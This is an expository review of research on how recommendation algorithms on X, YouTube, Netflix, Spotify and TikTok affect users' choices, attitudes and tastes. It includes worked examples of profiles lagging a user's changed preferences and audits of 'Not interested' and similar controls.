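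The slanted menus raised the liberal share of liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share of conservatives' choices by 12. The menus alone could have produced these changes, with no change in taste, because someone picking at random would have shown a change of about 12 points. Each menu favours the side of the last video watched, so a random picker would match the side of the opening video 75% of the time at the first choice, then 63%, 56% and 53%, which averages about 12 points above half.

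People's own preferences also affected what they watched. In both versions, liberals and conservatives watched 4 to 5 percentage points more videos from their own side than they would have by choosing at random. This experiment is rare in measuring both self-selection and the recommender's influence in the same setting.

Attitudes hardly moved. On an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the slanted menus had a detectable effect in only two cases, both in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Conservatives moved 0.03 toward the conservative end, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. Liu and colleagues calculate that the three experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have detected a large shift.

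One of their comparisons is close to the test of taste described earlier, in which two groups with different exposure choose from the same menu. The researchers randomly gave moderates either a liberal or a conservative opening video. Both groups chose liberal videos at about the same rate when the menus that followed were balanced, so the opening video had no measurable effect on those choices. When the menus were slanted, the group that had started with a conservative video chose far fewer liberal ones, because the opening video had led to different menus.

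In the fourth experiment, the 1,032 participants no longer chose what to watch. They saw a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on anyone's views, although moderates' views did depend modestly on whether the series was liberal or conservative.

None of the recommendations drew on participants' viewing histories, so the experiments did not reproduce a feed that learns about one person over time. Liu and colleagues also say that months or years of exposure could have effects that would not appear in their sessions. They cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges increased consumption of balanced news but had no detectable effect on attitudes.

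### Titles, podcasts and genres

Ruth's problem is with crime series, and the experiments on entertainment are far larger than those on politics. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all of whom worked for Netflix, followed 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during that time. Both groups had personalised recommendations throughout, so the experiment measures the effect of making a good recommender slightly better.

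The improvements moved viewing away from the biggest hits. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each title's share of the total and summing the squares, which gives 1 if everyone watches the same title and a number near 0 if viewing is spread thinly. Concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Most of the share lost by the top 5% of titles went to moderately popular ones, and the least popular half of the catalogue gained very little. Subscribers watched for 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more distinct titles.

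The proposed explanation is that a recommender recommends hits when it has too little data to predict who would like a less popular title. A better model can make that prediction with less data. If so, viewing on Netflix spread out because the company's profiles of its users became more accurate, while the users' tastes stayed the same.

However, watching more titles does not necessarily mean watching more genres. Ten little-known crime series count as ten titles, so Netflix's measure of concentration could fall even if Ruth watched only crime. The total can also hide changes in individuals' viewing. If Ruth and a neighbour each watch half crime and half documentaries, and then she switches to only crime and he to only documentaries, their combined viewing is unchanged although each person's viewing has narrowed.

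*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of podcast listening among about 900,000 Spotify Premium users in 17 countries. Personalised recommendations led people to listen to more podcasts and made each person's listening less varied, while listening across the whole service became more varied. This is the clearest evidence here that recommendations can narrow what an individual consumes. But it doesn't show that people's tastes narrowed, because someone with a fixed taste would also listen to a narrower range if the recommendations contained more of one kind of podcast.

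Another study covered by the survey examined two collaborative-filtering algorithms, which recommend items that similar customers liked or bought. The algorithms increased the variety of each person's purchases but reduced the variety of sales overall, the reverse of the Spotify result.

In a 2022 field experiment, a Chinese short-video platform spent a week boosting the ranking of videos in which celebrities told late-night viewers to go to bed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* compares 100,000 users in the boosted group with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

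If the recommender only detected an existing liking for celebrity content, as the study argues, the lasting change was in the profile and the feed. The size of the effect is surprising, though, because only about 18% of the boosted group had a reminder in their feed, and the boost stopped for each user after one showing. Some viewers may also have acquired a taste for celebrity clips. The study tries to separate these explanations by looking at which categories gained exposure and which users responded most, but it had no independent measure of taste.

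### Why the studies disagree

The X and YouTube results are more similar than they first appear. In both, the recommendations changed what people did on the platform but had no clear effect on hostility between parties. The effects on attitudes may also be similar in size. If the YouTube index had a standard deviation of 0.25, X's effect of 0.12 standard deviations would equal 0.03 on that index, which is close to the smallest effect the YouTube experiments could reliably detect.

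Exposure lasted 23 minutes in one study and seven weeks in the other. But length alone can't explain the pattern, because people who switched X's algorithm off for seven weeks showed no change in attitudes either. Gauthier and colleagues point to a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which also replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Taking the algorithm away from long-time users may come too late to show its influence. Many of Liu and colleagues' participants had presumably used YouTube for years as well, so the sessions may have added little to what they had already seen.

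The content also differed, with X's algorithm promoting conservative posts to users of all parties and the slanted YouTube menus giving people more of whatever they had just watched. An expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain on a different X experiment suggests that changing the ideological mix of a feed often has little effect, while changing how much hostility it contains has a measurable one. That experiment took place at the height of the 2024 US election and measured only short-term effects, so the effect may differ in size in calmer periods.

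It is unclear how far these findings apply to genres. Many people have held their views on gun control for years and share them with family and friends, which should make those views hard to shift. A liking for crime series is less entrenched. Liu and colleagues suggest that opinions on less prominent issues may be easier to change, and the same could be true of viewing habits. But people also tire of a genre, which may undo a shift without the recommender's help. None of these experiments followed people through months of watching one genre and then tested what they would choose from a neutral selection.

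### Whether reinforcement learning makes a difference

No study discussed here isolates reinforcement learning from other ways of ranking items. The X experiment compared a whole algorithmic feed with no algorithm. In the YouTube experiments, the researchers fixed the mix of recommendations themselves, so no system was learning how to keep people watching. Netflix's improvements combined changes to the weights on different user actions with new model designs and new input data. The short-video experiment changed only one part of the recommender, a single term in a ranking score.

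Outside researchers can choose between the feeds that a platform offers or rearrange its public recommendations, but they can't alter the policy behind them, and the company may change that policy during a study without telling anyone. Even a large and lasting effect of X's feed would therefore not confirm the simulations in which a long-horizon system learns to shift users' tastes to earn more reward later, nor would a null result from a system that doesn't plan ahead refute them.

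A direct test would assign two groups of users to versions of one recommender that differ only in the discount factor, with the same catalogue, reward and training data. After several months, both groups would choose from the same menu, and they would do so again some weeks later to show whether any difference had lasted. A company could run the two versions with existing methods, since Netflix already withholds improvements from a small fraction of its members at intervals to measure long-term progress. Giving both groups the same menu would be unusual, because it would measure something other than engagement.

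## Why does the profile lag behind a user who wants something else?

A recommender can keep showing Ruth crime for months after she wants something else because of the evidence it collects and how it averages that evidence. This can happen even in a myopic system, which lacks the incentive to steer people that planning ahead can create.

### Ruth's record in numbers

Suppose the app estimates Ruth's interest in a genre by dividing the number of items she clicked by the number it showed her. Over the winter it showed her 200 crime items, and she clicked on 120. It also showed her 10 documentaries, and she clicked on 2. Its estimates are therefore 0.60 for crime and 0.20 for documentaries. Her taste has since changed, and she would now click on 30% of crime items and 60% of documentaries. (The numbers are invented, and the sums assume that clicks arrive at exactly these rates.)

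An app that always shows the genre with the higher estimate will show crime. After $n$ more crime items, its crime estimate is

$$\frac{120+0.3n}{200+n}$$

The crime estimate falls to 0.45 after another 200 items and 0.35 after 1,000. It keeps falling towards Ruth's true rate of 0.30, but the documentary estimate wrongly stays at 0.20 because the app shows her no documentaries. The app therefore never switches, although she would click twice as often if it did. She could force a switch by refusing crime items, but she would have to refuse more than 400 in a row.

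Now suppose that one recommendation in twenty is a documentary, whatever the estimates are. After $N$ recommendations, the estimates are

$$\text{crime: } \frac{120+0.285N}{200+0.95N} \qquad \text{documentaries: } \frac{2+0.03N}{10+0.05N}$$

The estimates cross after about 275 recommendations, about 261 of them crime and 14 documentaries. If each genre's estimate also uses only that genre's last 50 showings, the winter showings drop out of the crime estimate after about 53 recommendations, and the estimates cross after about 67.

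| Recommendations since her taste changed | Always the higher estimate | One in twenty a documentary | One in twenty, last 50 showings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | crime 0.60, documentaries 0.20 | crime 0.60, documentaries 0.20 | crime 0.60, documentaries 0.20 |
| 67 | crime 0.52, documentaries 0.20 | crime 0.53, documentaries 0.30 | both 0.30 |
| 275 | crime 0.43, documentaries 0.20 | both 0.43 | already switched |
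| 1,000 | crime 0.35, documentaries 0.20 | already switched | already switched |

If the app showed no documentaries at all, dropping old showings would not be enough, because the crime estimate would settle at 0.30, still above 0.20. But real clicks are random, so at any given moment there would be about a 4% chance that a run of 50 showings with unusually few clicks had pushed the crime estimate below 0.20. This app would therefore probably try a documentary eventually, while an app that averages over her whole history has practically no chance of doing so.

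### A long past against a few new signals

A longer history makes the lag longer. If the app had shown Ruth 2,000 crime items and she had clicked on 1,200, its crime estimate would still start at 0.60. But with one documentary in every twenty recommendations, the estimates would take about 780 recommendations to cross instead of 275.

Averaging over everything makes sense if taste never changes, and some standard methods assume that it doesn't. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives two examples. Matrix factorisation learns a vector for each user and each item from a table of past ratings, which it treats as fixed. A contextual bandit learns by trial and error which item earns the most reward for a given user, and it typically treats the user's preferences as a fixed but unknown vector.

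The usual tests of accuracy may favour this assumption too. Burashnikova, Clausel and colleagues (2021), in *Recommender systems*, trained a model only on users whose behaviour was statistically the same in every period and depended on their whole history. On two advertising datasets, this filter removed nearly 99% of users, yet a standard accuracy score rose from 0.730 to 0.781 on one and from 0.457 to 0.499 on the other. On a set of film ratings, the same filter lowered the score slightly.

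This filter would remove users in the middle of a change, like Ruth. But users in the two advertising datasets averaged only one to three clicks, so the filter probably removed many of them for lack of data.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) measured the lag directly on YouTube in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They had logged-in bots replay the viewing histories of real people who watched a lot of far-right content. Some bots watched 30 videos from such a history and others 120, and then all of them switched to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate, mainstream sources.

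Within about 30 videos, the recommendations beside the video were as moderate as a centrist viewer's, however long the earlier far-right history was. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after a longer far-right history. Its average also became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90.

Thirty videos is a short lag, but the bots made the change unusually easy to detect. They watched the moderate videos in their script whether or not YouTube recommended them, and they never went back to the old content. Ruth mostly chooses from what the app offers, and her profile lags in the worked example mainly because this gives her so few chances to show what she now likes. If she searched for documentaries instead, and the app counted each one she played as a showing with a click, its documentary estimate would reach 0.60 after 10 plays.

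For two other reasons, the YouTube result may not carry over to genres. In 2019, YouTube changed its recommender to reduce the viewing of what it calls borderline content, so far-right videos may disappear from recommendations faster than crime series would. The bots also packed several months of viewing into two or three days.

### Learning only from what is on the screen

Ruth's record of ten documentaries is sparse, but real records are even sparser. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides a month of logs from Kuaishou covering 27,285 users and about 32 million videos. The average user received roughly 11,800 ordinary recommendations, less than 0.04% of the videos in the data. The logs contain no direct evidence of what that user would have thought of the rest.

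The researchers replaced occasional recommendations with videos picked at random from a pool of 7,583. This added only about 43 random videos per user over two weeks, and the pool was a tiny part of the catalogue.

An app could explore like this routinely, at some cost in engagement. Without such exploration, the profile's gaps tend to persist.

### Why cautious training makes the rich richer

Companies can't let an untrained policy learn by trial and error on millions of customers, so they often train it on logs of past recommendations and customers' responses. Offline reinforcement learning uses only these logs. It has to estimate the value of recommendations that rarely appear in them, and some of those estimates will be far too high by chance. A policy that chooses the recommendations with the highest estimated value will tend to choose these overestimated ones.

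The common remedy is caution. One version, called MOPO, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,p(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r(s,a)$ is the reward the model predicts for showing item $a$ to a user in state $s$, $p(s,a)$ measures how uncertain the prediction is, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model correctly predicts that Ruth's click rate is 0.6 for documentaries and 0.3 for crime. If the uncertainty is 0.40 for documentaries and 0.05 for crime, and $\lambda$ is 1, the penalised values are 0.20 for documentaries and 0.25 for crime. The policy therefore shows her crime, although she is more likely to click on documentaries.

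A similar penalty would delay the switch in the worked example. If the app showed one documentary in twenty and subtracted one standard error (a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance) from each estimate, the switch would come after about 420 recommendations instead of 275. The penalty would lower the estimate for documentaries more because the app had shown so few of them.

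In *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how this caution affects variety. The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer, which here means that categories already common in the logs are recommended even more. They built simulated users from two Kuaishou datasets and counted how often each policy recommended the dominant categories, meaning the most popular ones that together cover 80% of items in the training data.

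Increasing $\lambda$ on the first dataset raised the reward per recommendation, but it also raised the share of recommendations from dominant categories. In the main comparison, that share was 36% for a policy without the penalty and 48% for MOPO. Simulated sessions shortened from 15.6 recommendations to 12.8. On the second dataset, the share rose only from 31% to 34%, and session length barely changed.

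The sessions shortened partly because the simulation made users quit when the policy repeated a category too soon. Gao and colleagues based this rule on real logs. Among both Kuaishou viewers and Last.fm listeners, people whose day was more repetitive were generally less likely to return the next day, even compared with equally active users. This is a correlation, and people who were already losing interest may have used the app differently. But it suggests that this kind of repetition can hurt a company, so finding it in a feed is not evidence that it is profitable.

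The paper's own method, DORL, keeps the penalty for uncertainty but also favours situations where the old recommender had shown a wide range of items. On the first dataset, it brought the dominant share back to 38% and lengthened sessions to 26.7 recommendations.

This experiment defines dominance as popularity across all users, so it would not count documentaries as neglected if they are popular on Ruth's app in general. They could still be rare in the logs of people with histories like hers, and a penalty based on uncertainty would then make the recommender less likely to show them to her.

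### Many clicks, few complaints

By the time the estimates cross in the one-in-twenty version, Ruth has clicked on about 78 crime items and 8 documentaries since her taste changed. She likes documentaries twice as much, but she has clicked on more crime because the app has shown her so much more of it. A system that learns from her clicks without accounting for how often it showed each genre would treat them as new evidence of a strong taste for crime items.

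Ruth could tell the recommender that she wants something else, but users rarely do. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examines about 7,600 users of a video platform and finds that 60% reported fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, and over 95% reported fewer than one in 100. At a rate of one in 100, Ruth would have reported two or three of the 261 crime items, compared with her 78 clicks. At one in 1,000, she would probably have reported none.

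The study suggests that the reporting options take too many steps and that many people skip what they dislike instead. *USM* (2024), which describes a survey-based method for TikTok, says that low visibility also limits the use of such options. It warns that the shortage of negative signals can distort a platform's estimate of what its users want.

Even when a record contains dislikes, a model can treat them the same way as likes. In *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns*, Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev (2025) tested SASRec, a model that predicts a person's next item from the order of their earlier ones. They trained it on whole histories, including items people had rated poorly, and checked how often the next item was among its top ten recommendations.

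On a set of one million film ratings, the model's top ten included the user's next film 16.8% of the time when the user liked it and 18.4% of the time when they didn't. The model was predicting what people would watch, but showed no sign of predicting what they would enjoy. Training the same model only on liked films lowered the rate to 8.6% for films users didn't like, and only to 15.9% for films they did.

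The problem was less severe on data from a film and television service, with figures of 21.8% for liked titles and 14.6% for disliked ones. The researchers counted a title as disliked if the viewer had watched only a small part of it. A model of this kind would still learn something from a crime series that Ruth abandoned after ten minutes, but part of what it learned would be that one crime title tends to follow another.

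### Borrowing from similar viewers

Ten showings are too few to judge anyone's interest in documentaries, so recommenders also use what similar people did. This helps most new users. But the people similar to Ruth spent the winter watching crime shows, and their tastes may not have changed.

Suppose the app has shown 50 documentaries to viewers with records like Ruth's, and they clicked on 20% of them. If the app counts those showings as hers, and one recommendation in twenty is a documentary, the estimates cross after about 815 recommendations instead of 275.

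If Alice and Bob both like one item and Alice dislikes another, collaborative filtering will tend to predict that Bob dislikes the second item too. In *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) prove that a system with one vector per user can be unable to recommend some combinations of items together, even when it can recommend each item separately.

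For example, suppose an app places four titles around a circle: a crime series at 0°, a courtroom drama at 60°, a documentary at 120° and a cartoon at 240°. It recommends the two titles closest to the user's position. Someone who likes crime and documentaries equally would sit at 60°, where the top recommendation is the courtroom drama. No position would bring up the crime series and the documentary together, because another title lies between them in each direction around the circle.

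Ruth still enjoys some crime stories, so her feed could fill with things halfway between her old taste and her new one. Guo and colleagues propose giving each user several vectors, one for each interest, instead of just one.

There is some evidence that methods relying directly on similar users also adapt less when retrained. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, used five-star book reviews by 1,488 Goodreads members. They trained each method on data up to the end of 2013, relabelled half the books in the later data so that they looked new, and then retrained the method with data from 2014. They defined plasticity as the retrained model's accuracy on the later data minus the old model's.

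The method that recommends what the most similar readers liked scored 0.180 for plasticity, compared with 0.283 for matrix factorisation and 0.276 for a neural network. The researchers speculate that the first method essentially memorises past interactions, so new data add to the old without replacing them. They call the results preliminary. The readers' tastes did not change in any special way, and the test measures how well a method handles new books, which is only part of Ruth's problem.

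### Follows, lists and other screens

Some of the old content returns to the feed without the recommender having to estimate Ruth's taste. Any crime channels or series she saved during the winter may keep appearing, like the accounts that people followed on X. Each time she clicks on one, the click becomes new evidence that she likes crime content.

It is hard to say how much weight platforms give to follows. In the YouTube study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had some bots subscribe to the three channels each had watched most, and found little difference. But this was in a separate experiment on whether recommendations were more partisan than users' own choices, so it doesn't show whether subscriptions make recommendations slower to adjust when a user's taste changes.

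*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that after bots liked posts or followed accounts, the feed was more exploratory at first and then concentrated strongly on what the recommender had learned. But the researchers later examined the bots' personal data, which indicated that the recommender may have ignored these actions in some tests. Following an account on the website seemed to have no effect even for ordinary users.

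A platform can also have many feeds. *KuaiRand*, by Gao and colleagues, describes 15 settings in which Kuaishou recommended videos, such as its two-column screen and its full-screen player, each with its own policy. If such policies don't share everything they learn, Ruth could get documentaries on one screen and still find crime on the next. Any clicks she still makes on crime there could then feed back into a profile that the screens share.

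### How much of the catalogue a user can reach

All these causes limit how much Ruth's own actions can change her recommendations. Dean, Rich and Recht propose a way to measure this limit in *Recommendations and User Agency* (2019). An item is reachable if some permitted change to a user's ratings would make the system recommend it. The user's recourse is the percentage of unseen items that are reachable.

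They consider two kinds of permitted change. With history edits, the user can alter any rating she has already given. With reactions, her past ratings are fixed, and she can only rate a new batch of recommendations. To find the easiest way of reaching item $i$, they solve

$$\min_{\mathbf r \in \mathcal M(\mathbf r_u)} \operatorname{cost}(\mathbf r;\mathbf r_u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad i \in \pi(\mathbf r)$$

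Here $\mathbf r_u$ is the user's current list of ratings, $\mathcal M(\mathbf r_u)$ is the set of lists she could turn it into, and $\pi(\mathbf r)$ is the set of items the system would then recommend. For history edits, the cost is the size of the change in her ratings. For reactions, it is the size of the difference between her ratings and the system's predictions. If the system predicts 4 stars for each of two crime series, and she has to give them 1 and 2 stars to reach a documentary, the cost is 3 + 2 = 5 when the differences are added. The difficulty of recourse is the lowest cost of reaching an item, averaged over all reachable items.

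The choice of items to rate matters because of how matrix factorisation places a user:

$$\mathbf p = \mathbf v_0 + B\mathbf a$$

The user's vector $\mathbf p$ is the sum of a fixed part $\mathbf v_0$, which comes from ratings she can't change, and a part that depends on her new ratings $\mathbf a$. The matrix $B$ determines the directions in which the new ratings can move $\mathbf p$. In the simplified example, where $\mathbf p$ has one number for crime and one for documentaries, rating five pure crime series can change only the crime number. She can lower that number, but she can't use these ratings to tell the system that she has come to like documentaries.

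Dean and colleagues tested their measure on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films, using models with vectors of 16 to 512 numbers. Among users who had rated fewer than 100 films, the smallest model could recommend only about 60% of the films to anyone, whatever ratings they gave, while the two largest could recommend about 99%. The test can miss some reachable films, so these percentages may be too low. The films out of reach were generally less popular.

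They then looked at 100 randomly chosen users and the 1,000 most-rated films. When users could edit their whole history, a longer history gave them more recourse, up to a limit that was higher for the larger models. When users could only react to five new films, larger models gave them less recourse. A longer history also reduced recourse slightly, because the new reactions had to outweigh more fixed ratings.

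Five random films gave users slightly more recourse than the five with the highest predicted ratings. In a separate test with batches of 20, random films also made a target film easier to reach. Both results fit the worked example, in which the app learns most about Ruth's new taste from items her old profile would not have selected.

These figures overstate what users could do in practice, because the tests left out less popular films and allowed ratings as precise as 3.27 stars. They also cover only one round of feedback, and a film can count as reachable even if no one is likely to take the steps required. The measure of effort, however, overstates the difficulty for someone like Ruth. It counts a low rating for crime as effort because the system predicted a higher one, but her taste has changed, so a low rating is her honest opinion.

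## Do skipping, disliking and "Not interested" work?

Film ratings in a dataset can show which recommendations a user could reach in principle, but not how a live feed responds when a user rejects its recommendations. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on TikTok with scripted accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. Each account first showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting and then rejected the topic, and some later went back to watching it.

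An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results to create the interest. It then went through 200 videos in TikTok's "For You" feed, watching the on-topic ones in full and skipping the rest within two seconds. Cooking and sports betting each filled 44.5% of the feed, and fitness filled 38%. In the feeds of comparison accounts, which skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5%, and fitness and sports betting made up 1.5% each.

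The researchers then copied the accounts, so that several shared a viewing history and differed only in what they did next. In a test with cooking, they ran two copies for each of three behaviours, with 200 videos per copy. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no history of watching cooking.

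At 4.75%, each of these accounts saw only nine or ten cooking videos, so it needed to press the button only about that many times. Most people press such buttons far less often. At the reporting rates described earlier, a typical user would probably not press one at all in 200 videos. TikTok also makes the button hard to find, because users must open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

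A deliberate rejection can achieve more than a skip if the system gives it more weight. In the earlier example, Ruth had to refuse more than 400 crime items in a row before the app recommended a documentary. If the app counted each press of "Not interested" as 20 refusals, 21 presses would be enough.

Kaplan and colleagues then compared skipping with "Not interested" in five runs for each topic. "Not interested" left significantly fewer on-topic videos than skipping did in three of the cooking runs, three of the fitness runs and four of the betting runs. In the other five runs, skipping worked about as well.

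The comparison may be unfair to both methods. The skipping accounts skipped every video, so nothing in their behaviour singled out cooking. A person who skipped cooking and watched gardening would send a clearer signal. The "Not interested" accounts watched each on-topic video before rejecting it, so the button had to outweigh the interest shown by watching. The shares for cooking are also probably too low, because the language model that sorted the videos by topic missed about a fifth of the cooking videos when checked against human judgement.

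### When the account starts watching again

In the last stage, half of the rejecting accounts went back to watching every on-topic video, while the other half kept rejecting them. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if, over another 200 videos, an account that had gone back to watching received significantly more on-topic videos than its counterpart that was still rejecting them.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
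|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Altogether, 11 of 15 accounts relapsed after skipping and 5 of 15 after "Not interested". This suggests that the button has a more lasting effect, but with so few accounts, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time even if the two methods were equally effective.

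Relapse can be the right response, because these accounts were watching every on-topic video to the end, as a person whose interest had returned would. A system that didn't react would fail that person just as Ruth's app is failing her now. Ruth would want her feed to relapse if she rejected crime this spring and wanted it back in the autumn, but not if she had only watched one episode with a visiting friend. The experiment doesn't show how TikTok would respond to a single episode, because the accounts kept watching the topic throughout the last 200 videos.

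A relapse can also be small. If the account that was still rejecting cooking saw 5 cooking videos in 200, the other account would count as relapsed once it saw about 17. That is 8.5% of the feed, the same share the first comparison account received without ever showing an interest. Kaplan and colleagues report that the topic came to dominate many feeds again, but the relapse count doesn't show how many.

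It also doesn't show that TikTok remembered the old interest. To test for that, the researchers would have needed new accounts that started watching the topic during the same stage. If the topic returned to the old accounts' feeds faster than it built up in the new ones, the old accounts' profiles must have kept some trace of the original interest. The comparison accounts skipped everything, so they can't be used for this test.

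Relapses may have been rarer after "Not interested" because TikTok keeps counting old rejections against a topic, or because the accounts had too few on-topic videos to watch. An account can show renewed interest only in videos that reach its feed, and the button had removed most of the on-topic ones. Kaplan and colleagues limited each stage to 200 videos partly because further rejection might have left no on-topic videos for the last stage. The shortage would be worse for sports betting, which is much rarer on TikTok than cooking.

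A similar shortage kept the app from learning that Ruth likes documentaries. Such a shortage helps someone who is trying to stay away from gambling. It becomes a problem only if they press the button while irritated and later change their mind.

The scripted accounts rejected one topic more consistently than a person would, and they never took up another. A person who gives up cooking videos will probably watch something else instead, which could push cooking out of the feed faster. The accounts also never liked, shared or commented on a video, or followed anyone. Kaplan and colleagues therefore don't claim that real users would see effects of the same size, and they note that TikTok may change how its controls work.

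### Seven ways to clear a YouTube homepage

YouTube offers more buttons than TikTok. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) compared YouTube's buttons using 139 scripted accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion by atheists, the political left or the political right. This raised the topic's share of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%. Each account then repeated a single action 40 times. The table shows the resulting change in the topic's share of the homepage, averaged over the four topics.

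| Action | Average change in the topic's share |
|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" on a recommended video | −88% |
| Delete a watched video from the history | −77% |
| Press "Don't recommend channel" on a recommended video | −49% |
| Dislike a video watched earlier | −45% |
| Watch a video from a politically neutral news outlet | −38% |
| Open a recommended video and dislike it | −30% |
| Only refresh the homepage | +32% |

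Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" significantly reduced recommendations on all four topics. The order of the methods in the middle of the table means little, because each topic's figure comes from five accounts with ten recommendations each. Accounts that only refreshed the page showed a rise that was not significant for any topic, which suggests the numbers are noisy.

Forty deletions cleared nearly all of an account's watch history. This removed almost all videos on three of the topics from the homepage, but the share of antireligious videos fell only from 32% to 24%.

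After the account used "Don't recommend channel", the rejected channels supplied no more than 2% of homepage recommendations, but other channels on the same topic still supplied 16% to 24%. "Not interested" also reduced recommendations from channels that the account had never rejected. If Ruth's app had both buttons, the channel button would suit her for avoiding one producer's crime series, and "Not interested" would be better for avoiding the whole genre.

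None of the actions had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. The researchers always collected these beside the same on-topic video, and they suspect that the list depends more on what is playing than on the user's past actions. If so, pressing a button on the homepage won't do much to change what Ruth sees beside a crime series she is watching.

The same researchers surveyed YouTube users in the United States and received 274 usable responses. After adjusting for age and sex, they estimate that 94% of adult users know about the dislike button, but only 56% know about "Not interested" and 35% about "Don't recommend channel". People who had used the buttons against unwanted recommendations rated their effectiveness from 1 to 5. "Not interested", which had worked best for the scripted accounts, averaged 3.4, behind "Don't recommend channel" at 4.1 and deleting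 from the history at 3.8. Disliking averaged 2.5.

### The same buttons in people's hands

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes the experiment, which randomly assigned people to groups. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different signal in each of four groups: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a removal from the watch history. In the control group, it sent nothing.

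The researchers then paired each video that a person had rejected with the videos YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. They counted a pair as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs and used them to train a model to estimate similarity for the rest.

In the control group, about 2.3% of pairs were bad recommendations. All four signals reduced that rate, but even the best prevented fewer than half of the bad recommendations. "Don't recommend channel" and removing a video from the history worked better than "Dislike" and "Not interested", which had very small effects. Those small effects are hard to reconcile with the 88% reduction on the scripted accounts.

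Mozilla also checked whether rejected channels still appeared in recommendations. In the control group, 0.4% of later recommendations came from the channel of the rejected video, and "Don't recommend channel" reduced this to 0.1%. Some people may have caused the remaining recommendations by watching the channel again, perhaps after finding it through a search, but Mozilla doubts that this explains all of them.

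The buttons affected the homepage more than they affected the list beside a playing video, as in the test with scripted accounts. Their effect did not change noticeably over the weeks after a rejection. Bad recommendations became rarer over time in every group, including the control group, possibly because YouTube lets old interests fade or because different videos become popular. Someone who presses a button and sees an improvement a month later may therefore give the button too much credit.

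People gave more feedback when it took only one click. Volunteers who had the new button rejected about 80 videos for every 1,000 they watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. That difference was not statistically significant, because a few people gave far more feedback than the rest. When Mozilla left out anyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000, and the difference was significant.

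Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* surveyed 2,757 of the volunteers between December 2021 and April 2022. Among those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt that their recommendations had not changed at all, 27.6% felt that they had, and 23.0% reported mixed results. Almost a quarter of the mixed group said that unwanted videos went away and later came back. Some blamed themselves for clicking on clickbait. These volunteers had installed a tool for reporting bad recommendations, so they were probably less satisfied than the average user.

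Many of the users tried to control the feed by being careful about what they watched. There were 224 mentions of deliberately avoiding videos, and some people skipped videos they wanted to see for fear of getting too many like them. Skipping is an awkward way to correct a profile because the user has to give up watching videos to send the signal.

### Watching something else instead

Viewers can also push out an unwanted topic by watching something else. In the test of YouTube's buttons, watching neutral news reduced the old topic's share of the homepage by 38%, less than half the effect of "Not interested". It also takes longer, since a viewer has to watch dozens of videos.

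*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) tested whether watching debunking videos reverses the effect of watching conspiracy videos on recommendations. In March 2021, scripted accounts watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it, with ten runs for each of five theories. For theories about the 9/11 attacks, the share of promoting videos among the top ten recommendations beside a video rose from 14% to 43%, then fell to 13% after the debunking videos.

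Watching videos that promoted a theory made the recommendations significantly worse only for 9/11 and vaccines, so there was no clear bubble for the other theories. Watching debunking videos afterwards improved the recommendations for every theory except the faked moon landing.

Recommendations could improve while staying on the same subject. Tomlein and colleagues scored them by whether they promoted or debunked a theory. For an account that had watched 40 flat-earth videos, the score improved because debunking videos rose from 16% to 48% of recommendations. That is a good result for fighting misinformation, but many of the videos were still about the shape of the earth. Similarly, if Ruth swapped crime series for programmes criticising them, her feed would still be about crime.

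It is also unclear how much of the change came from the profile. Liu, Wu and Resnick point out that the first set of recommendations appeared beside a promoting video and the last beside a debunking one. The list could have changed only because a different kind of video was playing.

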